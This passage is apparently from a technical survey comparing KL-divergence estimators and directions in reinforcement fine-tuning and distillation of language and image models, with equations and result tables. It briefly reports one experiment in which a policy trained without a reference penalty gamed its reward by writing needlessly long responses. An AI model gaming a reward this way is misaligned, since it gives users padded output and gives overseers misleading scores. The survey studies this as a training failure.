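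In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, reverse KL reduced coverage without making training fail. On Countdown, with texts sampled from the student and a low learning rate, forward and reverse KL gave similar accuracy on a single attempt, but students trained with forward KL were considerably more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts.

They then trained the Countdown students further on a harder version of the game, with a reward for correct answers. Students previously trained under reverse KL at the low learning rate improved quickly, but their reward later collapsed. Narrow coverage might explain the collapse, but the direction of the KL does not predict it by itself, because students that had learned from the teacher's texts under reverse KL at the higher learning rate improved steadily and were among the best at the end.

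### How far a fine-tuned policy moves from its reference

The policy in reward fine-tuning normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so large gradients can appear only after training has moved it to outputs that have very low probability under the reference model.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, measured how far a student model moved from its starting point. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, using mathematics problems. After training, only 8.5% of the tokens the student wrote had a log-probability more than 1 nat away from the starting model's (a change in probability by a factor of more than 2.7). Training did not penalize the student for leaving its starting point, but the learning rate was low. A run with a stronger reward or a higher learning rate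 could move further.

A few tokens can still dominate the updates. When a program estimates the KL from one sampled token with probability p, the absolute gradients on all the logits add up to

2 × |log-ratio| × (1 − p).

A token that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts and the reference once in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9. In the rare batch that includes it, this sum is 13.8, even though the exact gradient on its logit is only 0.007. In Shao and colleagues' distillation runs, the 10% of tokens with the largest gaps between student and teacher accounted for 74.6% of the total. They note that the developers of the language model Kimi K3 limit the log-ratio for stability.

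But a larger gradient on rare tokens is not always harmful. Shao and colleagues gave up to twice the usual weight to tokens to which the student assigned low probability. Early gradient norms rose, but average accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems, improved from 39.4% to 43.1%, and entropy stayed about the same as in the ordinary run.

The reward and the penalty strength, beta, also matter in reward fine-tuning. Treating each output as a single choice in a softmax, the gradient of the penalised objective J with respect to its score is

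p_i [r_i − E_p(r)] − beta p_i [L_i − KL(p || p_ref)].

At the tilted target, the penalty's pull on an output exactly cancels the reward's push. If the penalty becomes much stronger than the reward, the policy has moved away from the target, and the penalty is pulling it back. This is useful if the correction is small, but with a high learning rate the correction can overshoot the target.

In the two-token example, suppose the first token earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 1. The reward pushes the second token's score up with a gradient of 0.25, and the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of 3.45 times beta. At beta = 1, the penalty is about 14 times as strong as the reward. At beta = 0.01, it is about a seventh as strong, and the second token's reference probability would have to fall to about 10^−43 for the two gradients to be equal.

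Distillation without a reward is closer to the first case, since the divergence has its full weight from the start and the student may begin far from the teacher. Distillation results therefore probably overstate the danger for a policy that starts at its reference and has a weak penalty. They are more relevant when the penalty is strong, the learning rate is high, or the reference is a different model from the one being trained. Loss of diversity, by contrast, was worst in the image experiments when the penalty was weak or absent.

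## Faulty estimates of the penalty's gradient

The previous section gives exact gradients, but training code can't compute the exact gradient of the KL divergence between two language models' responses, so it estimates the gradient from samples. Some of the most widely used estimates are wrong even on average.

The KL between responses is a sum over every possible response. There are infinitely many strings, so in general a program cannot add up the terms (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). Even with a limit of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 full-length responses. A program therefore samples responses from the policy and averages a quantity whose expected value equals or approximates the KL.

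### K1, K2 and K3

Let L be the log-ratio log p(y) − log p_ref(y) for an output y that the policy has generated. The three usual estimators, which John Schulman compared in a blog post, are

K1 = L;

K2 = L²/2;

K3 = L + e^(−L) − 1.

K1 averages to the reverse KL by definition, but it is negative for any output that the policy produces less often than the reference model does. K3 adds e^(−L) − 1 to K1, where e^(−L) is p_ref(y)/p(y). This ratio averages to one under the policy, so K3 has the same average as K1, but it is never negative. It also varies less than K1 when the two models are close. K2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the KL. For text, programs usually apply the estimator to each token's log-ratio and sum the results.

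The estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the program treats the estimate as a constant and subtracts beta times it from the output's score, as early RLHF systems did with K1. In the loss, the program differentiates the estimate with respect to the policy's parameters and uses the result in the update. GRPO popularized this placement, with K3.

### How a correct estimate gives a wrong gradient

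The policy's average of any quantity f is the sum of p(y) f(y). A change in the parameters alters both f and the probabilities, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E_p[f] = E_p[∇f] + E_p[f ∇log p].

The direct part, E_p[∇f], is the change in f for the outputs already sampled. The sampling part, E_p[f ∇log p], comes from the change in how often the policy produces each output. Placing the estimate in the loss gives only the direct part, because the samples are fixed by the time the program differentiates, while placing it in the reward gives only the sampling part. Tang and Munos (2025) describe the resulting errors in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

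For K1, ∇f is just ∇log p, because the reference model is frozen. Its average is

sum of p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇(sum of p(y)) = ∇1 = 0.

Using K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average. The sampling part, E_p[L ∇log p], is the whole gradient of the reverse KL, so using K1 in the reward is correct.

For K3, ∇f is (1 − e^(−L)) ∇log p. The 1 again contributes nothing on average, which leaves

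−sum of p(y) × [p_ref(y)/p(y)] × ∇log p(y) = −sum of p_ref(y) ∇log p(y).

This is the gradient of KL(p_ref || p), the forward KL. Since the two parts must add up to the gradient of the reverse KL, putting K3 in the reward gives the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

When K2 is used in the loss, its average gradient is E_p[L ∇log p], which is correct even though K2 is a biased estimate of the penalty. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, also notes that the reverse holds for K3, which is an unbiased estimate with an incorrect average gradient.

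Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The exact gradient with respect to the second token's score is 0.347 for reverse KL and 0.300 for forward KL.

| Estimator | Average estimate (true KL 0.223) | Average gradient, in the reward | Average gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.223 | 0.347 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.265 | 0.077 | 0.347 |
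| K3 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.300 |

K3 in the reward looks only weak here, but it can also push the policy away from the reference model. Following its gradient lowers the reverse KL minus the forward KL. In the earlier example with two modes of 0.9 and 0.1, that difference is 0 when the policy matches the reference model, −0.27 when the policy gives the second mode a probability of 0.001, and −0.95 when it gives it one in a million. Because K3 is positive for outputs the policy produces too rarely as well as for those it produces too often, subtracting it from the reward can make a rare output rarer still. The penalty can thus eliminate modes that a correct reverse KL penalty would protect, at least weakly.

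### Runs that did not optimise reverse KL

Tang and Munos found that several well-known papers, including the GRPO paper, put K3 in the loss or make similar mistakes in their pseudocode. They found the same kinds of mistakes in open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still has the problem.

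Runs with this code have a different optimum from the tilted target their papers describe. If each output is a single choice, the optimum is the forward KL one derived earlier, beta p_ref(x)/(Λ − r(x)). Tang and Munos confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. As they used more samples per update, the policy came closer to the forward KL optimum, while its distance from the tilted target levelled off.

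For text, K3 in the loss resembles forward KL only token by token. At each position, it gives the gradient of the forward KL between the two models' next-token probabilities, but the preceding text is sampled from the policy. A true forward KL would sample that text from the reference model.

It also protects rare outputs less than its average gradient would imply. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it a probability of one in a million. The average gradient on that token's score is −0.1, but almost all of it comes from the one sample in a million that contains the token, with a weight of about 100,000. Any batch without the token gives a gradient of about −0.0000001. Methods that train on stored samples from the reference model, such as DPH-RL, avoid this problem.

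Some of the evidence against reverse KL therefore concerns a different penalty. This evidence includes the mathematics results for DPH-RL's reverse KL baseline, which followed the standard GRPO code. Image models with Gaussian steps do not have this particular problem because the program can compute each step's KL exactly.

The mistake matters more the further the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the MATH competition problems with a beta of 0.001, and K3 in the loss gave similar rewards to the correct gradient at each level of KL. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, the correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, but K3 in the loss made little progress. This fits the earlier point that the two directions nearly agree only when the models are similar.

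The reverse KL fell faster still when the gradient included each token's effect on later tokens. A token with an ordinary log-ratio can lead into a passage where the two models' probabilities differ greatly. The full gradient lowers the probability of that token, but a loss that sums separate per-token penalties omits this effect. *What Broke & Why* treats K1 in the reward as equivalent to K2 in the loss, which is true only if K2 uses the log-ratio of the whole response.

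K3 in the loss is easy to repair when the samples are fresh. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K3 by a factor that equals 1 but has the gradient ∇log p. The product rule then gives

K3 ∇log p + (1 − e^(−L)) ∇log p = L ∇log p,

so the exponentials cancel in every sample. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gets the same result by keeping the value of K3 and substituting the gradient of K2, and warns that even this gradient is biased when the samples come from an older policy.

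### Four implementations of one penalty

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. The first test used a model of sequences of zeros and ones, small enough for the exact gradient to be known. The probability of a one at each step is σ(a + bc), where c is the number of ones so far and σ turns any number into a probability. The penalty was the reverse KL from this model to another with different values of a and b. In 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only K1 in the reward gave a gradient with little bias, while K3 in the reward gave the most biased gradient. K1 in the loss was biased but had relatively low variance, so its estimates were consistently wrong.

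They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems with RLOO, making one update per batch so that the samples always came from the current policy. They used beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Implementation | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for Qwen at 0.3 and 1, and for Llama at all values except 0.1 |
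| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every value, for both models |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

When Qwen trained stably with K1 in the loss, its accuracy was similar to that of a run without a penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise in this gradient caused the failures elsewhere. Chance may also have contributed, since Llama trained stably at a penalty strength of 0.1 but not at the weaker 0.05.

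The collapse with K3 in the reward has been attributed to bias and high variance. Bias alone cannot explain it, because training was stable with K3 in the loss, which is also biased. The difference seems to be the direction of the average gradient, which pulls the policy towards the reference model when K3 is in the loss but can push it away when K3 is in the reward.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. K3 had caused collapse when they used it only in the reward, which left out part of its gradient. When they put it in both the reward and the loss, the two parts added up to the correct gradient and training was stable. After 150 steps with a beta of 0.1, Qwen scored 60% on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, close to the 61% for K1 in the reward.

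The next table compares the two stable implementations at a beta of 0.05. The last three columns show results on college-level science questions, which were not part of training. The Qwen baseline was evaluated without chat formatting, as it scored lower with it.

| Model and penalty | MATH500 | MATH² | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 43.0 | 22.6 | 28.2 | 25.0 | 39.8 |
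| Qwen, K1 in the reward | 64.0 | 36.4 | 50.8 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen, K3 in the loss | 61.3 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama before training | 32.6 | 9.7 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama, K1 in the reward | 48.1 | 22.6 | 67.1 | 51.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama, K3 in the loss | 41.9 | 19.3 | 61.5 | 51.2 | 78.7 |

K1 in the reward did better on every test for both models, and again at a beta of 0.1. So the only one of the four implementations that really optimised reverse KL was both stable and the most accurate. The two implementations differ both in the direction of the KL and in whether they include each token's effect on later tokens, so either difference could explain the advantage.

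To explain the difference in accuracy, Shah and colleagues measured the policies during training. The forward KL from the reference model was lower with K3 in the loss, and the policy's entropy was lower with K1 in the reward. Both results fit the usual account of the two KL directions, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not explain the difference in accuracy. Lower entropy might mean less varied solutions, but the experiments did not measure how varied the solutions were.

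Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and these runs did not need the penalty for stability. Accuracy fell as beta rose, and the run without a penalty did best.

### Training on older samples

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so each update uses responses from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues tested this with an asynchrony level of 10, where the responses can be about ten updates old. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B on the arithmetic game Countdown for up to 350 steps, with a beta of 0.005.

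Training was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss, or with K3 in the reward. Putting K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it. Of these two, K1 in the reward again gave the more accurate model, scoring 66.4% on MATH500 compared with 63.7% for K3 in the loss.

Adding a reverse KL penalty stopped a run from failing, which is strong evidence against a simple link between reverse KL and instability. The evidence does not favour reverse KL over forward KL for stabilising training, since K3 in the loss also worked. None of the four implementations gives an unbiased gradient with older samples, so the stabilising effect did not depend on an unbiased gradient.

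K1 in the loss also becomes more dangerous when the samples come from an older policy p_old. The average of ∇log p is then no longer zero. It equals −∇KL(p_old || p), so lowering the loss drives the policy away from p_old. Training can keep lowering K1 indefinitely by making those samples less probable, whatever their rewards. Shah and colleagues saw this effect when they made four updates on each batch instead of one. Qwen's training with K1 in the loss then collapsed at every beta they tried, while training with K1 in the reward remained stable, also with four updates.

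### Gradient spikes in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a blank response and fill in tokens over several steps, in any order. These models have no convenient formula for the probability of a response, so Ou, Han and colleagues use a lower bound on the log-probability instead (*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, 2025). They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles with K1, K2 or K3 in the loss, making eight updates per batch.

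With K2, the reward rose steadily to the highest level of the three, and the gradient norm stayed smooth. With K1, the reward rose at first, then fluctuated widely and fell to zero. The KL estimate became strongly negative, as expected if the updates were making old samples less and less probable. With K3, the reward stayed low, and both the KL estimate and the gradient norm had rare but extreme spikes.

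The spikes come from the exponential in K3, which Ou and colleagues apply to the whole response. If the policy's log-probability is only 0.05 nats per token below the reference model's, the total difference over 256 tokens is 12.8 nats. K2's gradient then has a weight of 12.8, and K3's has a weight of about 362,000.

These spikes occur where the policy gives a response much less probability than the reference model does, whereas the large gradients of reverse KL itself occur in the opposite case. K3's average gradient is that of forward KL, which is bounded, but the estimates are unbounded because they use samples from the policy rather than the reference model.

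The choice between K2 and K3 matters much less when they are applied to single tokens. Ou and colleagues replaced K3 with K2 in d1, an earlier token-level method, and Sudoku accuracy changed from 26.7% to 26.3% for responses of 128 tokens and from 15.9% to 18.8% for responses of 512. *MDPO* (2025), another method for diffusion language models, also found only small differences between K2 and K3 in preliminary tests.

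### The same gradient with less noise

Amini and colleagues changed only the noise in the estimate. K1 uses only the log-ratio of each token the policy sampled. But the model has already computed a probability for every possible next token, so they calculate the exact KL at each position and add up the results over the response. This technique, called Rao–Blackwellisation, replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimate is still unbiased, is never negative, and has a variance no higher than K1's. The computation it requires grows no faster than that of generating the text.

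Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The true KL from the original model was about 6.76 nats. With one sample, the standard deviation was 0.16 for K1, 0.11 for the Rao–Blackwellised estimator and 2.54 for K3. K3's estimates also averaged 6.28, which they attribute to numerical problems. Schulman proposed K3 to reduce variance, and it did so in Tang and Munos's simulation, where the two distributions were similar. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, the policy occasionally wrote a negative review that the original model would have written far more often, which made p_ref/p enormous.

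They derived a matching Rao–Blackwellised estimator for the gradient, including each token's effect on later ones, and compared it with the correct K1 gradient in RLHF. In five runs with each estimator, the reward and the KL varied widely between runs with K1, but the Rao–Blackwellised estimator gave high rewards and moderate KL every time. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with beta between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellised estimator.

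This experiment isolates noise better than the others. Both estimators have the same average gradient, that of the reverse KL, so the difference in reliability must come from the variance of the estimate. However, the model was small, and variation between runs is different from collapse within a run.

### What an unstable run says about reverse KL

Shah, Ou, Amini and their colleagues set out to penalise reverse KL, and whether training was stable depended on how the code estimated it. With K3 in the reward, for instance, the code was unintentionally partly maximising forward KL. If a run described as using a reverse KL penalty collapses, that is therefore weak evidence against reverse KL unless the estimator and its placement are known.

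Reverse KL could still cause instability when the code is correct. An unbiased estimator matches the exact gradient on average, so if the exact gradient is very large, the estimate will be too, on average. Such large gradients were probably uncommon in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where the policies started as copies of their reference models. Testing whether the direction of the KL matters would require correct estimates of both forward and reverse KL, with equally strong penalties, on policies that have moved far from the reference.

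## What is gained and lost by choosing a mode-covering divergence

If reverse KL tends to leave modes out, a divergence that penalises missing ones, such as forward KL, could help. Some researchers oppose this change, arguing that mode seeking keeps a model away from poor outputs that lie between good ones and lets it gain more reward. Mode seeking may even help the model keep earlier abilities.

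### The case for reverse KL in preference training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, defend reverse KL for image models that learn from pairs of images, one of which people preferred. The standard method, Diffusion-DPO, trains on the pairs without a reward model. Li and colleagues show that if it used many samples from the reference model instead of pairs, its gradient would be that of a forward KL from the tilted target. They argue that the policy therefore spreads over everything people might like and produces blurry or diluted images. The wide Gaussian between two peaks is also spread too broadly.

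Their own method, DMPO, uses reverse KL. For each pair, let u be beta times the difference between the two images' log-ratios of policy to reference, with the preferred image first. Then σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the probability that the model assigns to the human choice, and 1 − k is the probability it should assign, where k is small. The loss is

σ(u) log[σ(u)/(1 − k)] + σ(−u) log[σ(−u)/k].

It is smallest at u\* = log[(1 − k)/k], which is 4.6 when k = 0.01. A forward KL between the same probabilities has the same minimum. A single pair offers only one number to adjust, so neither direction can drop a mode within it. The two directions do differ in their gradients:

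reverse KL: σ(u) σ(−u) (u − u\*);

forward KL: σ(u) − (1 − k).

At u = 0, where training starts, the reverse gradient is −1.15 and the forward gradient is −0.49. At u = −10, where the model ranks the pair badly wrong, they are −0.0007 and −0.99. Reverse KL therefore gives larger updates than forward KL on undecided pairs, but almost none on the pairs the model gets most wrong. This helps if those pairs are mislabeled but hurts otherwise. Diffusion-DPO also corresponds to k = 0, where u has no finite optimum, so some of DMPO's advantage may come from having a finite target.

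DMPO had the highest PickScore for every base model and test set. Li and colleagues also say it produces more diverse images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reverse KL performs better because it concentrates on the main mode.

### Two modes and forgetting

The argument about earlier abilities comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which uses forward KL to fit a fixed set of example answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models than supervised fine-tuning did, with similar or better results on the new task. To explain this, they treat a language model as a mixture of two distributions, one for what it already knows and one for the new task.

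A small example shows how the direction of the KL could matter. Suppose the policy is a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, an "old" one at 0 with weight 0.9 and a "new" one at 8 with weight 0.1. The target is the same except that its new mode is at 4, so only the new component needs to move. The table shows how strongly the gradient of each KL initially pulls the two means towards 4.

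| Divergence | Pull on old component | Pull on new component |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Reverse KL | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Many of the target's samples near 4 are more probable under the high-weight old component than under the new one, so minimizing forward KL moves the old component toward 4 to cover them. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, and those from the old component already fit the target.

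Both divergences are smallest when the policy matches the target, so in this example the damage under forward KL could be temporary. Reverse KL has an advantage here only because the policy already has a component for the new task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues then tested which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. They attribute the effect to training on the model's own samples, not to the KL penalty, so their results support on-policy training more than they support a reverse KL penalty.

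They also don't contradict the results for DPH-RL, which preserved earlier abilities with forward KL. Forward KL preserves whatever appears in the samples used to compute it. In supervised fine-tuning, those samples are examples of the new task, while in DPH-RL they are stored answers from the reference model.

### Steadier curves and lower reward

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, compare the two directions in a setting with two penalties. One is for leaving the frozen reference model, and the other is for leaving p_old, the recent policy that generated the latest samples. The objective is

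E_p[A] − beta [ω KL(p || p_ref) + (1 − ω) KL(p || p_old)],

where A is a response's reward minus the recent policy's average, and ω sets the balance between the penalties.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on helpful dialogue, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Changing the penalty towards the old policy to the forward KL, KL(p_old || p), gave steadier reward curves across three random seeds but a lower final reward. They conclude that mode covering prevents drastic updates but limits exploration too much for the policy to find better responses. Both versions used reverse KL for the penalty towards the frozen reference, so the experiment does not test the effect of changing that penalty's direction.

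The forward KL calculation also makes the result hard to interpret. It subtracts a multiple of (p_old/p) log(p_old/p) from the reward. If the code treats this quantity as a constant, as PPO normally does, the average gradient is not the gradient of the forward KL. Suppose the recent policy p_old gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the current policy p gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The quantity is −0.15 for the first token and 0.28 for the second. Subtracting it favors the first token, which p already overproduces, and so pushes p further from p_old.

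Another experiment in the same paper favours forward KL on both stability and reward. He and colleagues' main method, DAR, works out the tilted target for the two-penalty objective and fits the policy to it by forward KL. It trains on the recent policy's responses, each with the weight

(p_ref/p_old)^ω exp(A/beta),

capped at 20. When they optimised the same objective by reinforcement learning instead, the reward collapsed, while DAR trained steadily. On average over three tasks, judges preferred DAR's responses to the starting model's 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GRPO.

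The direction of the KL may not be the reason. The reinforcement learning version had no cap on weights, and DAR's cap has a large effect. With beta at 0.05, and ignoring the reference-model factor, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average already reaches the cap, while a response one standard deviation below average has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. DAR therefore mostly imitates above-average responses with equal weight and hardly uses the others, which is a much gentler procedure than reinforcement learning.

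The two penalties also serve different purposes. When He and colleagues removed the frozen reference by setting ω to zero, DAR produced needlessly long responses and failed to end 8% of them, which they describe as reward hacking. As with the moving references in image training, a penalty for moving away from the recent policy doesn't limit the total drift.

### Better coverage with reverse KL on mathematics

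*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares reverse and forward KL as the penalty towards the frozen reference. Its method adds the penalties of all later tokens to each token's own penalty. The table gives pass@16 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with K3 and with its forward KL counterpart.

| Test | No penalty | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
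| AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC23 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 48.6 | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL beat forward KL on five of the six tests. Pass@16 rewards coverage, so it should be the measure most favorable to a mode-covering penalty. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

Noise is another possible explanation. The program estimates forward KL from the policy's samples, using u log u − u + 1 with u = p_ref/p. For a token that is 1,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, the estimate is about 5,900, compared with about 990 for K3. The method then adds that amount to the penalty on every earlier token in the response.

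The results are also sensitive to details other than the direction of the KL divergence. Subtracting a rough average from the reverse KL penalty should only have reduced noise, but it lowered the MATH500 score from 84.8 to 68.3, a larger change than switching from reverse to forward KL caused.

Results from a larger model are stronger evidence that reverse KL need not reduce coverage. When the method trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base using the reverse KL penalty with K1, pass@16 was higher than without a penalty on all six tests. On AIME 2025, it was 45.2 with the penalty and 27.5 without it.

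Training collapsed at all three model sizes when the program subtracted the same penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small beta is. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why training with K1 in the reward was stable for Shah and colleagues.

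### Density-ratio weights in image distillation

For one-step image generators, the cost of covering modes appears directly in the gradient. Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025), in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, derive a formula for any f-divergence between a diffusion teacher and a one-step student. At an image x, let r be the teacher's density divided by the student's. The gradient is the average, over the student's noisy images, of

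h(r) [student's score − teacher's score] ∂x/∂θ, with h(r) = r² f''(r).

Here f is the function that defines the divergence. All divergences in the family compare the same two scores on the same images and differ only in the weight h(r).

| Divergence | Weight h(r) | r = 0.001 | r = 1 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | r/(r + 1) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
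| Forward KL | r | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

Forward KL gives a very large weight to images that the student produces too rarely and almost no weight to images that are improbable under the teacher, including any that lie between modes. Xu and colleagues see the low weight as an advantage, because the teacher's scores are least reliable where its density is low. None of the weights can recover a mode that the student never samples.

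Large weights make the gradient noisy. If the teacher and student are Gaussians with variance 1 and their means are a distance a apart, the variance of the forward KL weight is e^(a²) − 1. This is 1.7 when a = 1, 54 when a = 2 and about 8,100 when a = 3, so a few images can dominate an update. Jensen–Shannon weights never exceed 1. Even if they are rescaled to have the same average as the forward KL weights, their variance when a = 3 is at most 14.

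Xu and colleagues also have to estimate r. They train a discriminator, a network that gives the probability D that an image is real rather than generated, and estimate r as D/(1 − D). If D rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the forward KL weight rises from 99 to 999, while the Jensen–Shannon weight hardly changes. To reduce noise, they normalise the ratios and the weights.

On small images, the mode-covering divergences did better. On CIFAR-10, reverse KL had an FID of 2.13, Jensen–Shannon 2.00 and forward KL 1.92. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the figures were 1.27, 1.16 and 1.21, in the same order. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the student covers, differed by at most 0.02 among the three on either dataset, so reverse KL dropped few modes here, if any.

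The ranking of the divergences changed when Xu and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 using COYO-700M, a much larger set of captioned images. Despite the normalisation, the forward KL loss fluctuated far more than the Jensen–Shannon loss, and forward KL gave a worse FID (8.70 compared with 7.45). Reverse KL scored 8.17 in their main comparison, so forward KL seems to have done worst of the three. Xu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator estimated r poorly on this dataset.

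Jensen–Shannon also gave slightly more varied images than reverse KL. The average similarity between images in a batch fell from 0.50 to 0.49 with weak guidance and from 0.67 to 0.65 with strong guidance. Guidance strength affected similarity much more than the choice of divergence did.

With still stronger guidance, training diverged under both reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Removing the discriminator's loss did not help, but limiting the size of the teacher's score prevented the failure in preliminary tests, so large scores seem to have caused it rather than mode seeking.

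### Instability with Jensen–Shannon

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-Instruct*, had the opposite experience with Jensen–Shannon. They write each f-divergence as a sum over noise levels of weighted squared differences between scores, then differentiate that sum. The resulting gradient has two parts, one of which grows with the cube of the score difference. Its weight is

2r² f''(r) + 4r³ f'''(r) + r⁴ f''''(r).

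This is zero for reverse KL, forward KL and their sum, the Jeffreys divergence. It is −2r²/(r + 1)³ for Jensen–Shannon and 4r² for the chi-squared divergence.

Wang and colleagues often saw unstable training with Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared. On CIFAR-10, models trained with these divergences had FIDs of 5.23 and 4.37, compared with 1.52 for both KL directions and 1.46 for Jeffreys. They attribute the instability to the complicated weights. This is plausible for chi-squared, whose weight grows with the square of r, but less likely to explain the instability of Jensen–Shannon, whose weights are both bounded. The cubic term is a more likely cause, since it grows 1,000-fold when the score difference grows tenfold. Xu and colleagues' gradient has no such term, which would explain why Jensen–Shannon was steady in their experiments.

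Whether a divergence seeks or covers modes does not predict these failures. Wang and colleagues class Jensen–Shannon as mode-seeking and chi-squared as mode-covering, and both were unstable. (Luo is also an author of *Uni-Instruct*, which classes the score-based penalty in Diff-Instruct\* as a form of reverse KL.)

In a test on three-dimensional objects, forward KL gave foggier results than reverse KL. It also had a lower aesthetic score (2.46 compared with 4.45), though both scores come from a single prompt for a vase. Wang and colleagues suggest that training was less stable because forward KL needs a discriminator, which reverse KL does not.

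### Schedules and trajectory matching

One compromise is to use both directions in turn. Wang and colleagues trained with reverse KL until it converged and then switched to forward KL, which lowered FID on ImageNet from 1.35 to 1.02. They don't report an equally long ImageNet run with reverse KL alone, so the extra training may account for much of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, they continued training from the same model with each divergence, and FID reached 1.48 with forward KL and 1.50 with reverse KL.

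*Alpha-Divergence Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces APO, a method that starts near forward KL and moves towards reverse KL only while the reward is improving and the policy is confident. With APO, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained stably on mathematics problems and performed about as well as with GRPO. This shows that a schedule can work, but not that it improves on a fixed divergence.

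Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, change the quantity that training rewards. For each prompt, their method generates 27 images by splitting the denoising process into three branches at three points. Let q_i be image i's share of the group's exponentiated rewards, and p_i the share of the group's total probability that the policy gives to the path leading to it. The learning signal for each image is

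A_i = log q_i − log p_i.

An image gets a higher signal if its reward is high or if the policy rarely produces it. The bonus for rarity grows only logarithmically, so even a path with one millionth of the group's probability gets a bonus of 13.8. Clipping then limits the size of each update.

Li and colleagues prove that the average of A_i, weighted by q_i, is a forward KL, and conclude that TMPO covers modes. However, their loss doesn't use those weights. It counts every sampled image equally, and the policy generated the samples. Apart from the clipping and a constant shared by the group, the average gradient of the loss is

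E_p[(log p − log q) ∇log p],

which is the gradient of the reverse KL from the policy to a target proportional to the exponentiated reward.

TMPO's results are therefore better evidence for changing the target than for changing the direction of the divergence. On three tasks with the image model FLUX.1-dev, TMPO improved diversity by 9.1% on average over the best earlier methods. It also had the highest GenEval accuracy and PickScore. The target contains no reference model, so only the starting point and the clipping keep the images close to those of the pretrained model.

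In a toy experiment with a mixture of Gaussians, GRPO with a KL penalty collapsed onto one high-reward mode, while TMPO covered them all. In DMPO's toy experiment, samples also concentrated on one mode, but the paper presents this as a success. Whether mode seeking is a fault depends partly on whether the other modes are worth keeping.

### Patterns across the comparisons

| Comparison | Divergence measured against | Coverage | Reward or quality | Stability |
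|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, penalty | Recent policy | – | Reverse KL higher | Forward KL steadier |
| He and colleagues, fit | Tilted target | – | Forward KL higher | Reverse KL version collapsed |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | Frozen reference | Reverse KL higher on five of six tests | – | Depended on where the penalty entered |
| Xu and colleagues, small images | Teacher | Almost equal | Forward KL better than reverse | Jensen–Shannon steadier than forward KL |
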